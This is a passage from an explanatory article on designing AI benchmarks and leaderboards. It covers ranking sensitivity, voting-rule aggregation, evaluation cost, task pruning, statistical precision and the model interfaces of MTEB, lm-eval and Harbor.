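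Sensitivity measures how far the overall ranking can move under changes that leave each task's own ranking of the models unchanged. For cardinal benchmarks, the change is label noise, which replaces the correct answers to some test questions with random ones. All models should score about the same on the altered questions, so the noise adds about the same amount to every model's score and shrinks the gaps between models. Keeping a share α of a task's correct labels therefore has the same effect on the overall ranking as multiplying the task's weight by α.

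For example, suppose model A scores 80 on the first task and 40 on the second, while model B scores 60 and 55. A leads on average, by 60 to 57.5. If half the labels in the first task are randomised and guessing gives 50%, A's score on that task falls to 65 and B's to 55. A still scores higher on it, but B now has the higher average, 55 to 52.5. Halving the weight of the first task, with the original scores, also puts B ahead, with 30 + 55 = 85 points to A's 40 + 40 = 80. B leads whenever the first task has less than three quarters of the second task's weight.

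The sensitivity of a cardinal benchmark is the largest change in ranking that any such set of weights can produce:

Sensitivity = the maximum of d(r, r′) over all weights α₁, …, αₙ between ε and 1.

Here r is the original ranking, r′ is the new one, and ε is the smallest share of labels that any task must keep. Zhang and Hardt measured the distance d in two ways. The first, Kendall distance, is the share of model pairs that change order. The second, the largest rank change, is the number of places moved by the model that moves furthest, divided by m − 1, the most places any model could move.

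For ordinal benchmarks, the change is adding models. The researchers ranked the top 20% of models against each other, then looked for the set of lower-ranked models that would disturb that order most if added.

### What the experiment found

They applied these measures to seven cardinal benchmarks, including MTEB, and eleven ordinal ones. On the cardinal benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for Kendall distance and 0.77 for the largest rank change. On the ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

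| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 (about 85 places) |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 (about 62 places) |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 (about 9 places) |

They plotted MTEB but did not print its values. The Open LLM Leaderboard was the most diverse of the real cardinal benchmarks even though it had only six tasks. Its tasks ranged from mathematics to common sense, whereas GLUE's were more alike.

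Zhang and Hardt also pointed out that the Open LLM Leaderboard had few entry requirements, which let in more unusual models. So ranking diversity, like redundancy, depends on the models as well as the tasks.

The ordinal results are weaker evidence than eleven independent benchmarks would provide. Seven of the benchmarks come from HEIM, a benchmark for image generators, and use the same 26 models. Three more come from HELM. Zhang and Hardt also had to fill in missing scores, which may have distorted their diversity estimates. More than half of the ordinal benchmarks had a largest rank change of at least 0.5, but on HEIM this can mean a move of only two places, because the top 20% of 26 models is about five models.

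### Is the relationship built into the measures?

A more diverse benchmark does give a less stable ranking, to some extent. If a benchmark has no diversity, every task puts the models in the same order, and no choice of positive weights can change that order.

The other end of the scale is nearly as predictable because the main experiment allowed extreme weights. A task could keep just 1% of its correct labels. On a six-task benchmark, one task could have full weight and the other five 1% each, which would give the first about 95% of the total. The overall ranking would then be close to that task's own ranking. Sensitivity in this setting therefore largely measures how far the most unusual tasks are from the average, which is close to measuring diversity again.

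The charts also include artificial benchmarks. One repeats a single task 100 times, and another assigns scores at random. These two are at opposite ends of the scale by design, so if the reported correlations include them, the relationship will look stronger than it is among the real benchmarks.

In a third, more informative comparison, Zhang and Hardt divided the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, an image-recognition test, into 20 random groups and treated each group as a task. Even extreme weights on the tasks hardly changed the ranking of 112 models, because all 20 tasks measured much the same thing. Reweighting matters when the tasks measure different things, and then the designer has to decide how important each one is.

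For this reason, calling the changes irrelevant is questionable. In the example with models A and B, A's lead on the first task shrinks from 20 points to 10. Someone who thinks a 20-point lead is important will consider that change relevant. The experiment is better evidence about disputes over weights than about the effects of trivial errors.

### What happens under ordinary changes?

Milder reweighting still had large effects in the worst case. When every task had to keep at least 10% of its labels, the largest rank change on the real cardinal benchmarks was between 0.18 and 0.71. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, even when every task had to keep half its labels, 13% of model pairs could change order and one model could move about 45 places. Designers could easily disagree by a factor of two about how much a task should count.

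But a search for the worst weights doesn't show what a typical choice would do. In their multilingual results, Enevoldsen and colleagues give two averages for each of twelve models. The first counts all 132 tasks equally, so the 43 classification tasks have about a third of the weight. The second counts eight task categories equally, so classification has an eighth. The two averages still put all twelve models in the same order. On the same project's benchmark for Indian languages, two pairs of neighbouring models changed places, but the models in each pair had been no more than half a point apart.

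These twelve models were easy to separate, with averages from 41.4 to 63.2. Rankings are less stable at the top of a crowded leaderboard. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) recalculated the ranking of 37 models on HELM 1,000 times, each time drawing 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16 core scenarios, with repeats allowed. Each draw counted some scenarios more than once and dropped others, so the weights were random rather than chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible. Leading pairs of models changed places about 22% of the time. Removing one low-ranked model could also change the leader, which is the problem that Arrow's theorem predicts for win rates.

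Part of the instability came from the way HELM grouped its data. When Perlitz and colleagues counted each of the 40 datasets separately, leading pairs changed places only 14% of the time. Grouping is supposed to prevent one skill from dominating the total, but datasets in the same group did not rank the models more similarly than datasets in different groups. A designer who groups tasks should check that tasks in the same group rank models more similarly than tasks in different groups.

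More diversity makes a ranking depend more on the choice of weights, but this mostly affects models with close scores. A half-point lead on a diverse benchmark is poor evidence that one model is better in general, since a different but reasonable set of weights could reverse it.

### Would a different voting rule help?

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, proposed replacing the average with rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. They tested five of the eight rules in their software by starting with two random systems from a leaderboard, adding the others one at a time and counting how often an addition changed the ranking of the first two. They also counted ties. The table gives their averages over 50 runs and includes ranking by the ordinary mean for comparison.

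| Rule | What it rewards | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE | Tied systems on GLUE (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | A high average | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | Winning more head-to-head contests than it loses | 2.76 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Minimax | Avoiding heavy head-to-head defeats | 2.94 | 1.14 | 21 |
| Plurality | First places | 5.26 | 1.98 | 25 |
| Borda | Beating many systems on each task | 7.96 | 5.38 | 0 |
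| Dowdall | High places, with 1 point for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 9.10 | 4.24 | 0 |

In a head-to-head contest, the system that does better on more tasks wins. The other three rules are Condorcet, which selects a system only if it beats every other one head to head; Threshold, which favours systems that rank last on the fewest tasks; and Baldwin, which repeatedly removes the system with the lowest Borda score.

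The more stable voting rules are stable partly because they leave more systems tied. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems in ties, and Minimax left 21. Copeland is a better compromise because its ranking changed less often than Borda's and had only six ties. The test probably overstates the problem for established leaderboards, since adding a third system can change a ranking of two more easily than adding a 31st can change a ranking of 30.

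The choice of rule can also change what people conclude from a benchmark. When Plurality or Dowdall replaced the average, the human baseline on GLUE rose 13 places, to second, because humans were still the best at several tasks. A researcher who wants to know whether machines have overtaken people at everything GLUE tests would learn more from the count of first places than from the average.

MTEB's maintainers chose the Borda count for their newer leaderboards. On each task, a model gets one point for every model it beats, and the model with the most points overall ranks first. In the multilingual results, multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth, ahead of multilingual-e5-small, even though its average score was lower (52.0 against 55.5). The mpnet model had the best pair classification score of the twelve models but did badly on retrieval, and a very bad result lowers a model's average more than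 its Borda count.

Enevoldsen and colleagues adopted the Borda count because earlier research had found it more robust for comparing language systems. It makes MTEB's ranking less sensitive to differences in scale between tasks' scores, but makes it sensitive to the addition of new models, because Borda points are the same wins that HELM counts, before HELM divides them by the number of contests. In the nine-task example, the Borda scores are 10, 10 and 7, and the fourth model causes the same change.

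*Metritocracy* (2025), a paper on choosing representative metrics, notes that Colombo and colleagues proposed Borda as an approximation to the Kemeny rule. That rule picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the tasks' rankings of the models, but is very hard to compute for many models.

### When is a consistent ranking possible?

If each pair of models is compared separately, and the model that does better on a majority of tasks wins, other models can't affect the result. But the pairwise results can form a cycle. In the nine-task example, model 1 beats model 2 by six tasks to three, model 2 beats model 3 by seven to two, and model 3 beats model 1 by five to four, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

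Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, argue that this is less of a problem than Arrow's theorem suggests. The theorem requires a method to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks don't produce every combination. They identified three patterns in which majority voting satisfies Arrow's other conditions and always gives a consistent ranking (the first two also need an odd number of voters):

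- Single-peaked rankings: it is possible to arrange the models along a line, for example from small to large, so that every voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models contains a group that every voter places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- Near-agreement: no two voters disagree about more than one pair of models.

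This study treated metrics, such as accuracy, running time and answer length, as the voters instead of tasks. On the Human Aging questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The second GPT-4 beat each of the other two models on two of the three metrics. Majority voting therefore gave a consistent ranking even though each metric put a different model first.

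Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics on all 57 MMLU subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. By searching, they found at least one circular result in 51 of the 57 subjects, so here too the worst case was much worse than the typical case.

Consistency was most common when the metrics measured nearly the same thing. With three versions of accuracy, majority voting always worked. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it worked in 80.84% of cases. This supports Zhang and Hardt's point that disagreement makes ranking harder, but a good deal of disagreement may be harmless. Most of the sets contained only a few models, and larger sets met the three conditions less often. MTEB's maintainers therefore can't infer from these results how often majority voting would work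 for hundreds of models on more than a hundred tasks.

The study's advice is still useful for larger benchmarks. A designer should check whether the majority results form a consistent ranking, and publish it if they do. If they don't, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, the designer can publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, as a shortlist for readers to choose from. Of the 80 datasets tested from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. Eighteen of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

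### Publishing profiles and letting users choose the weights

Perlitz and colleagues recommend keeping scores for different abilities separate where possible. Like HELM, MTEB publishes both an overall ranking and a task profile, which lists each model's results by task or task type. In the multilingual results, GritLM-7B came second overall but had the best retrieval score (58.3, compared with 57.1 for the overall leader).

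*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes a problem with the single ranking on LMArena, a site that ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. LMArena gives each model one quality score, which assumes that the model's chance of winning is the same whoever is voting. The ranking may therefore not represent a large group of users with different needs. The paper draws on social choice theory for ways to represent such groups, but this is difficult because the votes cover only a small part of all possible comparisons.

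Readers who need one ranking can choose their own weights, but how to apply those weights is also a somewhat arbitrary choice. Rofin and colleagues ranked seven models for a hypothetical user who weighted performance at 40%, efficiency at 30% and fairness at 30%. DistilBERT won when they applied the weights to the individual tests and ran one Borda count, but ALBERT won when they ranked the models within each area first and then combined the three rankings. DeBERTa, which had the best average performance, didn't win under either method. Designers who let users set a leaderboard's weights should therefore explain exactly how the leaderboard applies them.

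Designers can also report how much the ranking depends on the weights. Zhang and Hardt released BenchBench, a package that calculates diversity and sensitivity from any table of results. Its worst-case figure would be more useful if reported with the range of ranks each model gets under weights that real users might choose.

Some conclusions hold for any task weights. For each of the 22 SuperGLUE systems, Rofin and colleagues looked for weights that would let it beat or tie with every other system head to head. They found such weights for ten systems. T5, for instance, could win if two of the reading tests had half the weight each and the other tasks had none. No weights worked for the other 12 systems, so a user who compares models head to head could rule them out before deciding which tasks matter most.

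## What does breadth cost to run, and how much can be cut?

Every task that a designer adds for diversity has to run on each model in the comparison and on each new model released later. This already took a lot of computing in 2022. According to Enevoldsen and colleagues, testing one language model with seven billion parameters on HELM takes more than 4,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, or about five and a half months on a single chip. MTEB was faster to run because producing a vector takes much less computing than writing an answer, but a moderately large model could still need two days for the English tasks.

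Agents cost more to run because they call the model again at every step. For their Harbor study, Shi and colleagues ran 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks three times in each of 16 configurations, for a total of about 318,000 attempts. These runs cost more than $300,000 and used 226 billion input and output tokens (words or pieces of words), an average of about a dollar and 710,000 tokens per attempt.

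Even this sum paid for only a sample of the more than 310,000 tasks in the 54 benchmarks. The researchers drew random subsets of the largest benchmarks, such as 150 of the 210,630 questions in MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. Running every task at the same average price would have cost about $14 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because about two thirds of the omitted tasks are MMMLU's multiple-choice questions.

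Costs like these limit who can check a company's claims. Shi and colleagues relied on grants from the companies whose models they tested, and on support from cloud providers. This need not bias the results, but a university group without such grants would have to test fewer models, use fewer tasks or skip the repeats. Enevoldsen and colleagues were concerned about speakers of less widely used languages, who often lack both data and computing power, and so may be unable to afford to run a benchmark that covers their own languages.

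### Savings that leave the scores alone

The safest way to save money is to avoid doing the same work twice. In Flores, a translation dataset, the same English sentences appear alongside their translations into many languages. MTEB's original software embedded the English sentences again for every language pair, which meant embedding 410,000 texts. MMTEB reduced that number to 1,012 by caching each vector the first time it was computed. Some multilingual datasets smaller than 10 megabytes also took hours to load because they consisted of many tiny files. MMTEB reorganised the files and the loading code, which made loading almost 100 times faster.

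Shi and colleagues ran each benchmark in stages to avoid a different kind of waste. They first ran about 1% of the tasks in every configuration, then 10%, then the rest, without repeating any. If an agent failed to install or a scoring program crashed, they could find out before paying for the full run.

### Making each task smaller

In MTEB's clustering tasks, a standard algorithm sorts document vectors into groups, and the score measures how well the groups match the true labels. The original version embedded all the documents and clustered them in several separate sets. MMTEB embeds one sample, usually 4% of the documents, and clusters ten sets drawn from it, which can overlap.

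Enevoldsen and colleagues compared the two versions on nine English tasks with 13 models. The new version was 16 times faster on average, and its average rank correlation with the old one was 0.96. When they used ranks that accounted for statistical significance, the average correlation fell to 0.92, and the correlation for one of the two Reddit tasks fell to 0.74. A method that preserves rankings well on average can still distort them on a particular task, so designers should check each task.

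Retrieval tasks take a lot of compute because the model has to embed every document in a collection, and the largest collections have more than five million. For each query, MMTEB combined the results of three search systems and kept the 250 highest-ranked documents. It also limited each dataset to 1,000 queries, so no collection has more than 250,000 documents. These include "hard negatives", which look relevant but aren't. Removing the obviously irrelevant documents should make little difference to scores, since a good model would rarely rank them near the top.

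The developers tested seven models on smaller and smaller versions of two datasets to see how much they could cut. On Natural Questions, which has one relevant document per query, the ranking of the models stayed the same even with only one hard negative per query, although the scores became very high. On TREC-COVID, which has more than 500 relevant documents per query, the ranking became unstable once there were only 100 hard negatives per query, probably because a small collection leaves out many of the documents that a model should find. The developers chose 250 hard negatives per query to leave a margin, but two datasets are weak evidence for a setting that they applied to many.

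### Dropping whole tasks

For the new English benchmark, Enevoldsen and colleagues first replaced each task with its smaller version. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. They then cut the number of tasks from 56 to 41, mostly by removing those whose scores they could predict from the others, and the correlation fell to 0.90. With twelve models, swapping four separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking would give a correlation of 0.97, and dropping one model five places would give 0.90.

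Not all of that change is error, because a lower correlation with the old ranking can be an improvement when that ranking has a known fault. The developers also removed Natural Questions and MS MARCO, another search dataset, because many models train on them. Three small English models did worse on the new benchmark, probably because they had trained on both.

The new benchmark uses only 2% of the original documents. GritLM-7B, one of the larger models, finishes it in 3.11 hours on one H100 GPU, and a small model takes 0.81 hours. (The two-day figure for the old version was for an older, slower chip, so not all of the difference comes from the smaller benchmark.)

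Designers who need to save money should usually shrink tasks before removing any. Perlitz and colleagues' 2023 experiment with HELM supports this, since the leading models often changed rank when the set of scenarios changed.

### How few tasks could a benchmark need?

Shi and colleagues looked for redundancy inside each benchmark by picking the few tasks whose scores best matched the benchmark's overall results, then ranking the 16 configurations on those tasks alone. With three tasks per benchmark, these rankings had an average correlation of 0.923 with the full rankings across 52 benchmarks.

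| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks analysed | Correlation with 3 tasks | With 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | Collecting information from many web pages | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| BFCL | Calling software tools correctly | 104 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| CyberGym | Cybersecurity | 10 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

They attributed CyberGym's low figure to the variety of its tasks. That may be right, but the analysis included only ten CyberGym tasks, so even the full ranking was based on very little data. BFCL is better evidence that some benchmarks are hard to cut down this way, because even its ten best tasks gave a correlation of only 0.82.

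The average of 0.923 overstates how easy it is to cut tasks, because the researchers chose the three tasks after seeing all the results and tested them on the same 16 configurations. In a benchmark with 200 tasks, a few will match the overall ranking partly by luck. The finding is good evidence that small representative sets exist, but a designer who hasn't yet run the full benchmark wouldn't know which tasks to choose. The researchers also ran a fairer test by repeating their prediction of hidden scores within each benchmark. The predictions beat guessing each task's average in 41 of 53 benchmarks, with a median improvement of 24.3%.

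Scores on ResearchCodeBench were the hardest to predict from other benchmarks, but its 212 tasks were very similar to one another, with a single factor explaining 78.4% of the variation between configurations. FinanceAgent had the same pattern, at 69.5%. Cutting most of the tasks from either benchmark might therefore lose very little, but dropping the whole benchmark would lose information that the other benchmarks don't provide.

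### Choosing informative questions

Another way to choose tasks comes from educational testing. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

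Suppose a is 2 and two models have abilities of 0 and 1. On a question with a difficulty of 0.5, their chances of answering correctly are 27% and 73%. On a question with a difficulty of 3, they are 0.2% and 1.8%, so the first question separates the models far better. A very easy question would be as unhelpful as the very hard one, because both models would almost always get it right.

Many of Harbor's tasks were too easy or too hard in this sense. The average score was above 0.9 on 22.0% of the tasks and below 0.1 on 14.6%. On 731 tasks, all 16 configurations had the same score, so those tasks did not affect the ranking. At the average price, running them cost about $33,000.

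To use the theory, a designer estimates a and b from the answers of earlier models. A new model then answers a small set of well-chosen questions, and the designer estimates its ability from those answers and uses that to predict its answers to the rest. The set can be the same for every model, or it can be adaptive, with software picking each question to suit the ability estimated so far. *Efficient Benchmarking* (2023) and *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) were early attempts to test language models with fewer examples, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used adaptive sets.

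According to Shi and colleagues, later tests found that predictions from a subset get worse for stronger models (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) and that very small benchmarks need more items than people had assumed (Yauney and colleagues, 2026). The first problem is serious because people usually most want to compare the strongest models. The simple version of the theory also describes each model with a single ability, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at code and poor at law. It also needs answers from many models, and eight would be too few to estimate the difficulty of thousands of agent tasks with any confidence.

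### Predicting scores without running the benchmark

A researcher can also skip a benchmark and estimate the model's score from its results on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) introduced a method for this called BenchPress, which Shi and colleagues adapted for agents. Their version takes a weighted average of two predictions, and it gave the typical error of 0.063 in their redundancy analysis. The first prediction uses the five benchmarks whose scores are most closely related to those on the missing one. The second assumes that two underlying factors explain the whole table of scores. Used alone, the first had a typical error of 0.081 and the second 0.069.

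The combined error of about six points is small enough to help decide which benchmarks are worth running, but too large to rank close competitors. In the Harbor study, for example, the estimated average scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were within five points of one another after accounting for the agent harness.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined 133 benchmarks to see how factors such as the number of available scores and their spread affect the size of prediction errors. They used the results, along with disagreement between prediction methods, to estimate how reliable each prediction is. Someone with a limited budget could then run the benchmarks with the least reliable predictions and accept estimates for the others.

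Stored results are often incomplete, though. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) deals with data in which few models have been tested on a task (sparse) and different models have mostly answered different questions (unpaired). In the hardest case, the model whose score is being predicted has never been tested on the task, so the prediction has to rely on that model's answers to other tasks and on other models' answers to this one.

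### From 6,627 tasks to 82

Harbor-Index's builders wanted a short list of hard, sound tasks that a team could run repeatedly, rather than a subset that would reproduce the scores on the full collection.

| Stage | How the builders selected tasks | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | Tasks from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Difficulty filter | Kept tasks that three leading models solved in at most 33% of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
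| AI audit | Gemini 3 Flash checked that the tests matched the instructions and that the difficulty was genuine | 307 |
| Human review | One senior or two junior reviewers checked each task | More than 110 |
| Final choice | Three senior reviewers chose for difficulty, diversity and insight | 100 |
| Repair | At least two senior reviewers examined each task, fixed faults and dropped tasks that stayed broken or became too easy | 82 |

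The order of the stages saved money. The difficulty filter used existing results, and the AI audit left only 307 tasks for people to read. But the first filter depended on the $300,000 evaluation, so Harbor-Index was expensive to build even though it is cheap to use.

A full run costs between $4 and $293, depending on the model and the harness. GPT-5.5 with Codex cost $178. More expensive runs did not always solve more tasks. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 8.5% of the tasks for $205 with Claude Code and 9.8% for $52 with the simpler Terminus-2 harness.

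Some of the decisions that made Harbor-Index small and cheap also affect its scores. The builders typically set a task's time limit at 1.2 times the fastest time they had recorded for a leading model. Of the 1,476 attempts in the published results, 453 ran out of time without an answer. The six lower-scoring models timed out about twice as often as the top three. Some of those six might have solved more tasks with longer limits, so the scores partly measure speed.

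The difficulty filter probably also put Gemini 3.1 Pro at a disadvantage. The filter used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published ranking includes newer versions of the first two but the same Gemini model, which was therefore tested on tasks chosen partly because it had failed them. It solved 13.4% with its own harness, compared with 20.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28.0% for GPT-5.5. The newer models may well be better, but these gaps are likely to exaggerate the difference.

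### The statistical price of a small benchmark

A small benchmark also gives less precise scores. If the tasks are a random sample and the model tries each one once, the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the score would typically be from the rate on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a pass rate of 28%:

- with 82 tasks, √(0.28 × 0.72 / 82) ≈ 0.050, or 5 percentage points;
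- with 6,627 tasks, √(0.28 × 0.72 / 6,627) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 points.

The larger collection has about 81 times as many tasks but only a ninth of the error. Halving a benchmark therefore does little harm if it is large, but can make a small one useless for comparing similar models.

GPT-5.5 solved 23 of the 82 tasks (28%) and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 (21%). With 82 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 28% runs from about 18% to 38%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 6.7 points, almost as large as the 7.3-point gap. The actual standard error is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks and likely found many of the same ones hard. Calculating it requires knowing how many tasks were solved by exactly one of the two models.

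The formula is only a guide here because Harbor-Index's tasks are not a random sample. The 0.6-point figure for the full collection is also optimistic. The collection's 6,627 tasks come from 54 benchmarks, and tasks from the same benchmark resemble one another, so they contain less information than as many unrelated tasks would. Repeating each task three times, as in the large evaluation, reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but doesn't make the choice of tasks more representative.

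### Why a subset can fail on new kinds of model

All methods for removing redundant tasks rely on results from existing models, and a new kind of model may not follow the same pattern. In MMTEB's results, for example, four multilingual e5 models rank in the same order on the benchmark for European languages as on the one for Indian languages. Someone who had tested only these four could have concluded that the Indian tasks added nothing to the ranking and dropped them to save money. But GritLM-7B, which is built on a different base model, came first on the European benchmark and only fifth on the Indian one, behind even the smallest e5 model. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute this to the models' early training, since GritLM's base model had learned mostly from English, while the base model for the largest e5 models had learned from 100 languages.

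The smaller retrieval collections have a similar weakness, because their documents were selected using three existing search systems. If a new model ranks certain irrelevant documents highly and none of the three systems did, those documents may be missing from the collection, which would make the model's score too high.

A designer can guard against this by keeping the tasks that were cut and running a random sample of them on any model with a new design or training method. If the model does much worse on the sample than the short benchmark predicts, it needs the full test.

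## How can one interface run every model, and what does it leave out?

A new kind of model can also be hard to run. An evaluation framework communicates with models through an interface, which specifies what the framework sends and what the model must return. A small interface makes it easy to add models. But if a model needs something the interface doesn't provide, its score may be too low, or the framework may not be able to test it.

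### MTEB: texts in, vectors out

Muennighoff and colleagues built all eight of MTEB's original task types on one operation, turning a list of texts into vectors. In a retrieval task, the software works as follows:

1. It sends the model all the queries and documents and receives their vectors.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between each query and each document.
3. It ranks the documents for each query from most to least similar.
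4. It scores the ranking with a metric called nDCG@10, which gives more credit the nearer a relevant document is to the top of the first ten.

Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0) and three documents have the vectors (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Their similarities to the query are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so they rank in that order. If only the second document is relevant, the score is 1/log₂3, or about 0.63. It would be 1 if that document ranked first.

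The other task types use the vectors differently. For summarisation, the software compares each machine-written summary with all the human-written ones and keeps the highest similarity. It then checks whether these similarities rank the summaries in the same order as human judges did. For every task type, the model receives only texts, with no indication of the task.

### lm-eval: prompts in, text or probabilities out

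Language models need a different interface. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe lm-eval, an evaluation framework they develop at the research group EleutherAI and elsewhere. It is meant to run any benchmark on any model, whereas HELM prescribes a particular set of tests.

For some tasks, lm-eval prompts the model to write an answer and compares it with a reference answer. The comparison is difficult because the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" and "It's the French capital". The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem.

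For a multiple-choice question, the framework sends the question with each possible answer in turn, and the model returns the probability it assigns to that answer. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice, so the framework doesn't have to interpret written text.

This method still requires decisions, such as whether to adjust for answer length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. An answer of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of 0.125, so it would lose to a one-token answer with a probability of 0.2. It would win if the framework adjusted for length by taking the average per token.

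### Harbor: any agent on any task

An agent may run commands, edit files and search the web before it finishes, so testing it takes more than a single prompt and reply. Shi and colleagues' Harbor-Index describes every Harbor task by an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution that shows the task can be done.

Harbor starts the environment in isolation, gives the agent the instruction, lets it work, runs the tests and records the score. In HumanEvalFix, for example, the agent must repair a faulty Python function, and the tests run the repaired version. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the agent saves a grid of numbers to a file, and the test checks whether it matches the correct grid exactly.

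Harbor doesn't depend on how an agent reaches its result, so it can run a simple research program or a company's complete coding product on the same task.

### How much work does a shared format save?

If m benchmarks and n agents each have their own format, connecting every pair takes m × n pieces of code. With a shared format, each benchmark and each agent needs only one, for a total of m + n. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. With 80 benchmarks, the total is 102 pieces of code instead of 1,760. Adding an agent takes one instead of 80, and adding a benchmark takes one instead of 22.

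These figures overstate the labour saved, because researchers normally test on a few popular benchmarks and nobody would have written code for all 1,760 pairs. The larger benefit is that new comparisons become practical. Shi and colleagues ran four agent harnesses on 54 benchmarks, a total of 216 combinations, using at most 58 connections.

Some connections also take more work than others. An adapter, the code that translates an existing benchmark into the shared format, has to reproduce the original environment and scoring. SpreadsheetBench relied on software that runs only on Windows, so its adapter had to use LibreOffice instead. The scoring program for DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, needed 11 corrections before it gave the benchmark's reference answers full marks.

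### What MTEB's first interface left out

MTEB's interface was too limited for some models from the start. In the 2022 tests, the SGPT search models used different special tokens for queries and documents. For tasks other than retrieval, Muennighoff and colleagues treated every text as a query. When Chung and colleagues tried to reproduce developers' reported scores, they found that later models needed even more from the interface.

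| What the model needs | Example | What a plain list of texts leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | E5 | Whether to put "query:" or "passage:" before a text |
| Different prompts for different task types | Nomic's models | Whether the text is for search, classification or something else |
| Prompts on some texts only | NV-Embed, which adds them to queries but not to documents | Which texts are queries |
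| Vectors left at their original length | Nomic's ModernBERT model | Whether the framework should normalise the vectors |
| Custom settings | jina-v3, which loads different add-on weights for different task types | Which setting to use |
| Extra encoding stages | CDE | When to run each stage and what to store between them |

Prefixes matter because developers train some models on texts that include them. Without the prefix, these models get unfamiliar input and less information about whether a text is a question or a possible answer.

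This is why the BGE models scored too low until MTEB supported prefixes. MTEB's leaderboard used to collect scores from developers' model pages, and the developers knew which prefixes to use. The problem became apparent when the maintainers replaced those scores with ones they could verify. It would have been hard to notice without the earlier scores, because a model without its prefix still returns valid vectors and gets a plausible score.

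Normalisation means scaling a vector to a length of 1 without changing its direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, but other calculations don't. Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0) and two documents have (0.8, 0.6) and (3, 4). Their cosine similarities to the query are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first document ranks higher. The dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, gives 0.8 and 3, so the second ranks higher. The classifier and the clustering algorithm in MTEB are also sensitive to length. A framework that normalises every vector may therefore change a model's scores even if it uses cosine similarity for search.

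### How MTEB widened its interface

The maintainers responded by giving models more information, including the task type, the language and any prompts for the task. Chung and colleagues say this information is "likely to be available at inference time", meaning when someone uses the model. A search engine's code, for example, distinguishes queries from documents, so a benchmark can fairly give the model the same information.

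Very specific prompts are harder to justify. According to *Massive Text Embedding Benchmark*, a 2024 guide to the mteb package, a developer could set one prompt for a whole task type or one for just the queries of a single dataset, such as NFCorpus. A company can reasonably write a prompt for its own application, but a developer who tries many prompts on NFCorpus and keeps the best one has tuned the model to the test.

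The package now also requires a record for each model, covering, among other things, whether the model uses instructions, how much text it can take and which similarity measure it needs. The record can include custom code for loading the model. This makes fair treatment more likely, but adding an unusual model now takes more work than the 2022 design suggested.

Version 2 of the package changed the interface again. A model now receives batches of input that can include other media as well as text, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2*. For retrieval, MTEB's release notes describe a separate search interface, in which the framework passes the queries and task details to a search system that returns results for scoring.

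The package automatically adapts ordinary embedding models to this search interface, along with cross-encoders, which read a query and a document together. Models that need their own index, such as those similar to ColBERT, can use the interface directly. Systems therefore no longer have to produce one vector per text to take part in retrieval tasks, as they had to in 2022. However, developers who use the interface directly also control how their system stores, compares and ranks documents, so the score applies to the whole search system and is weaker evidence about the quality of its vectors.

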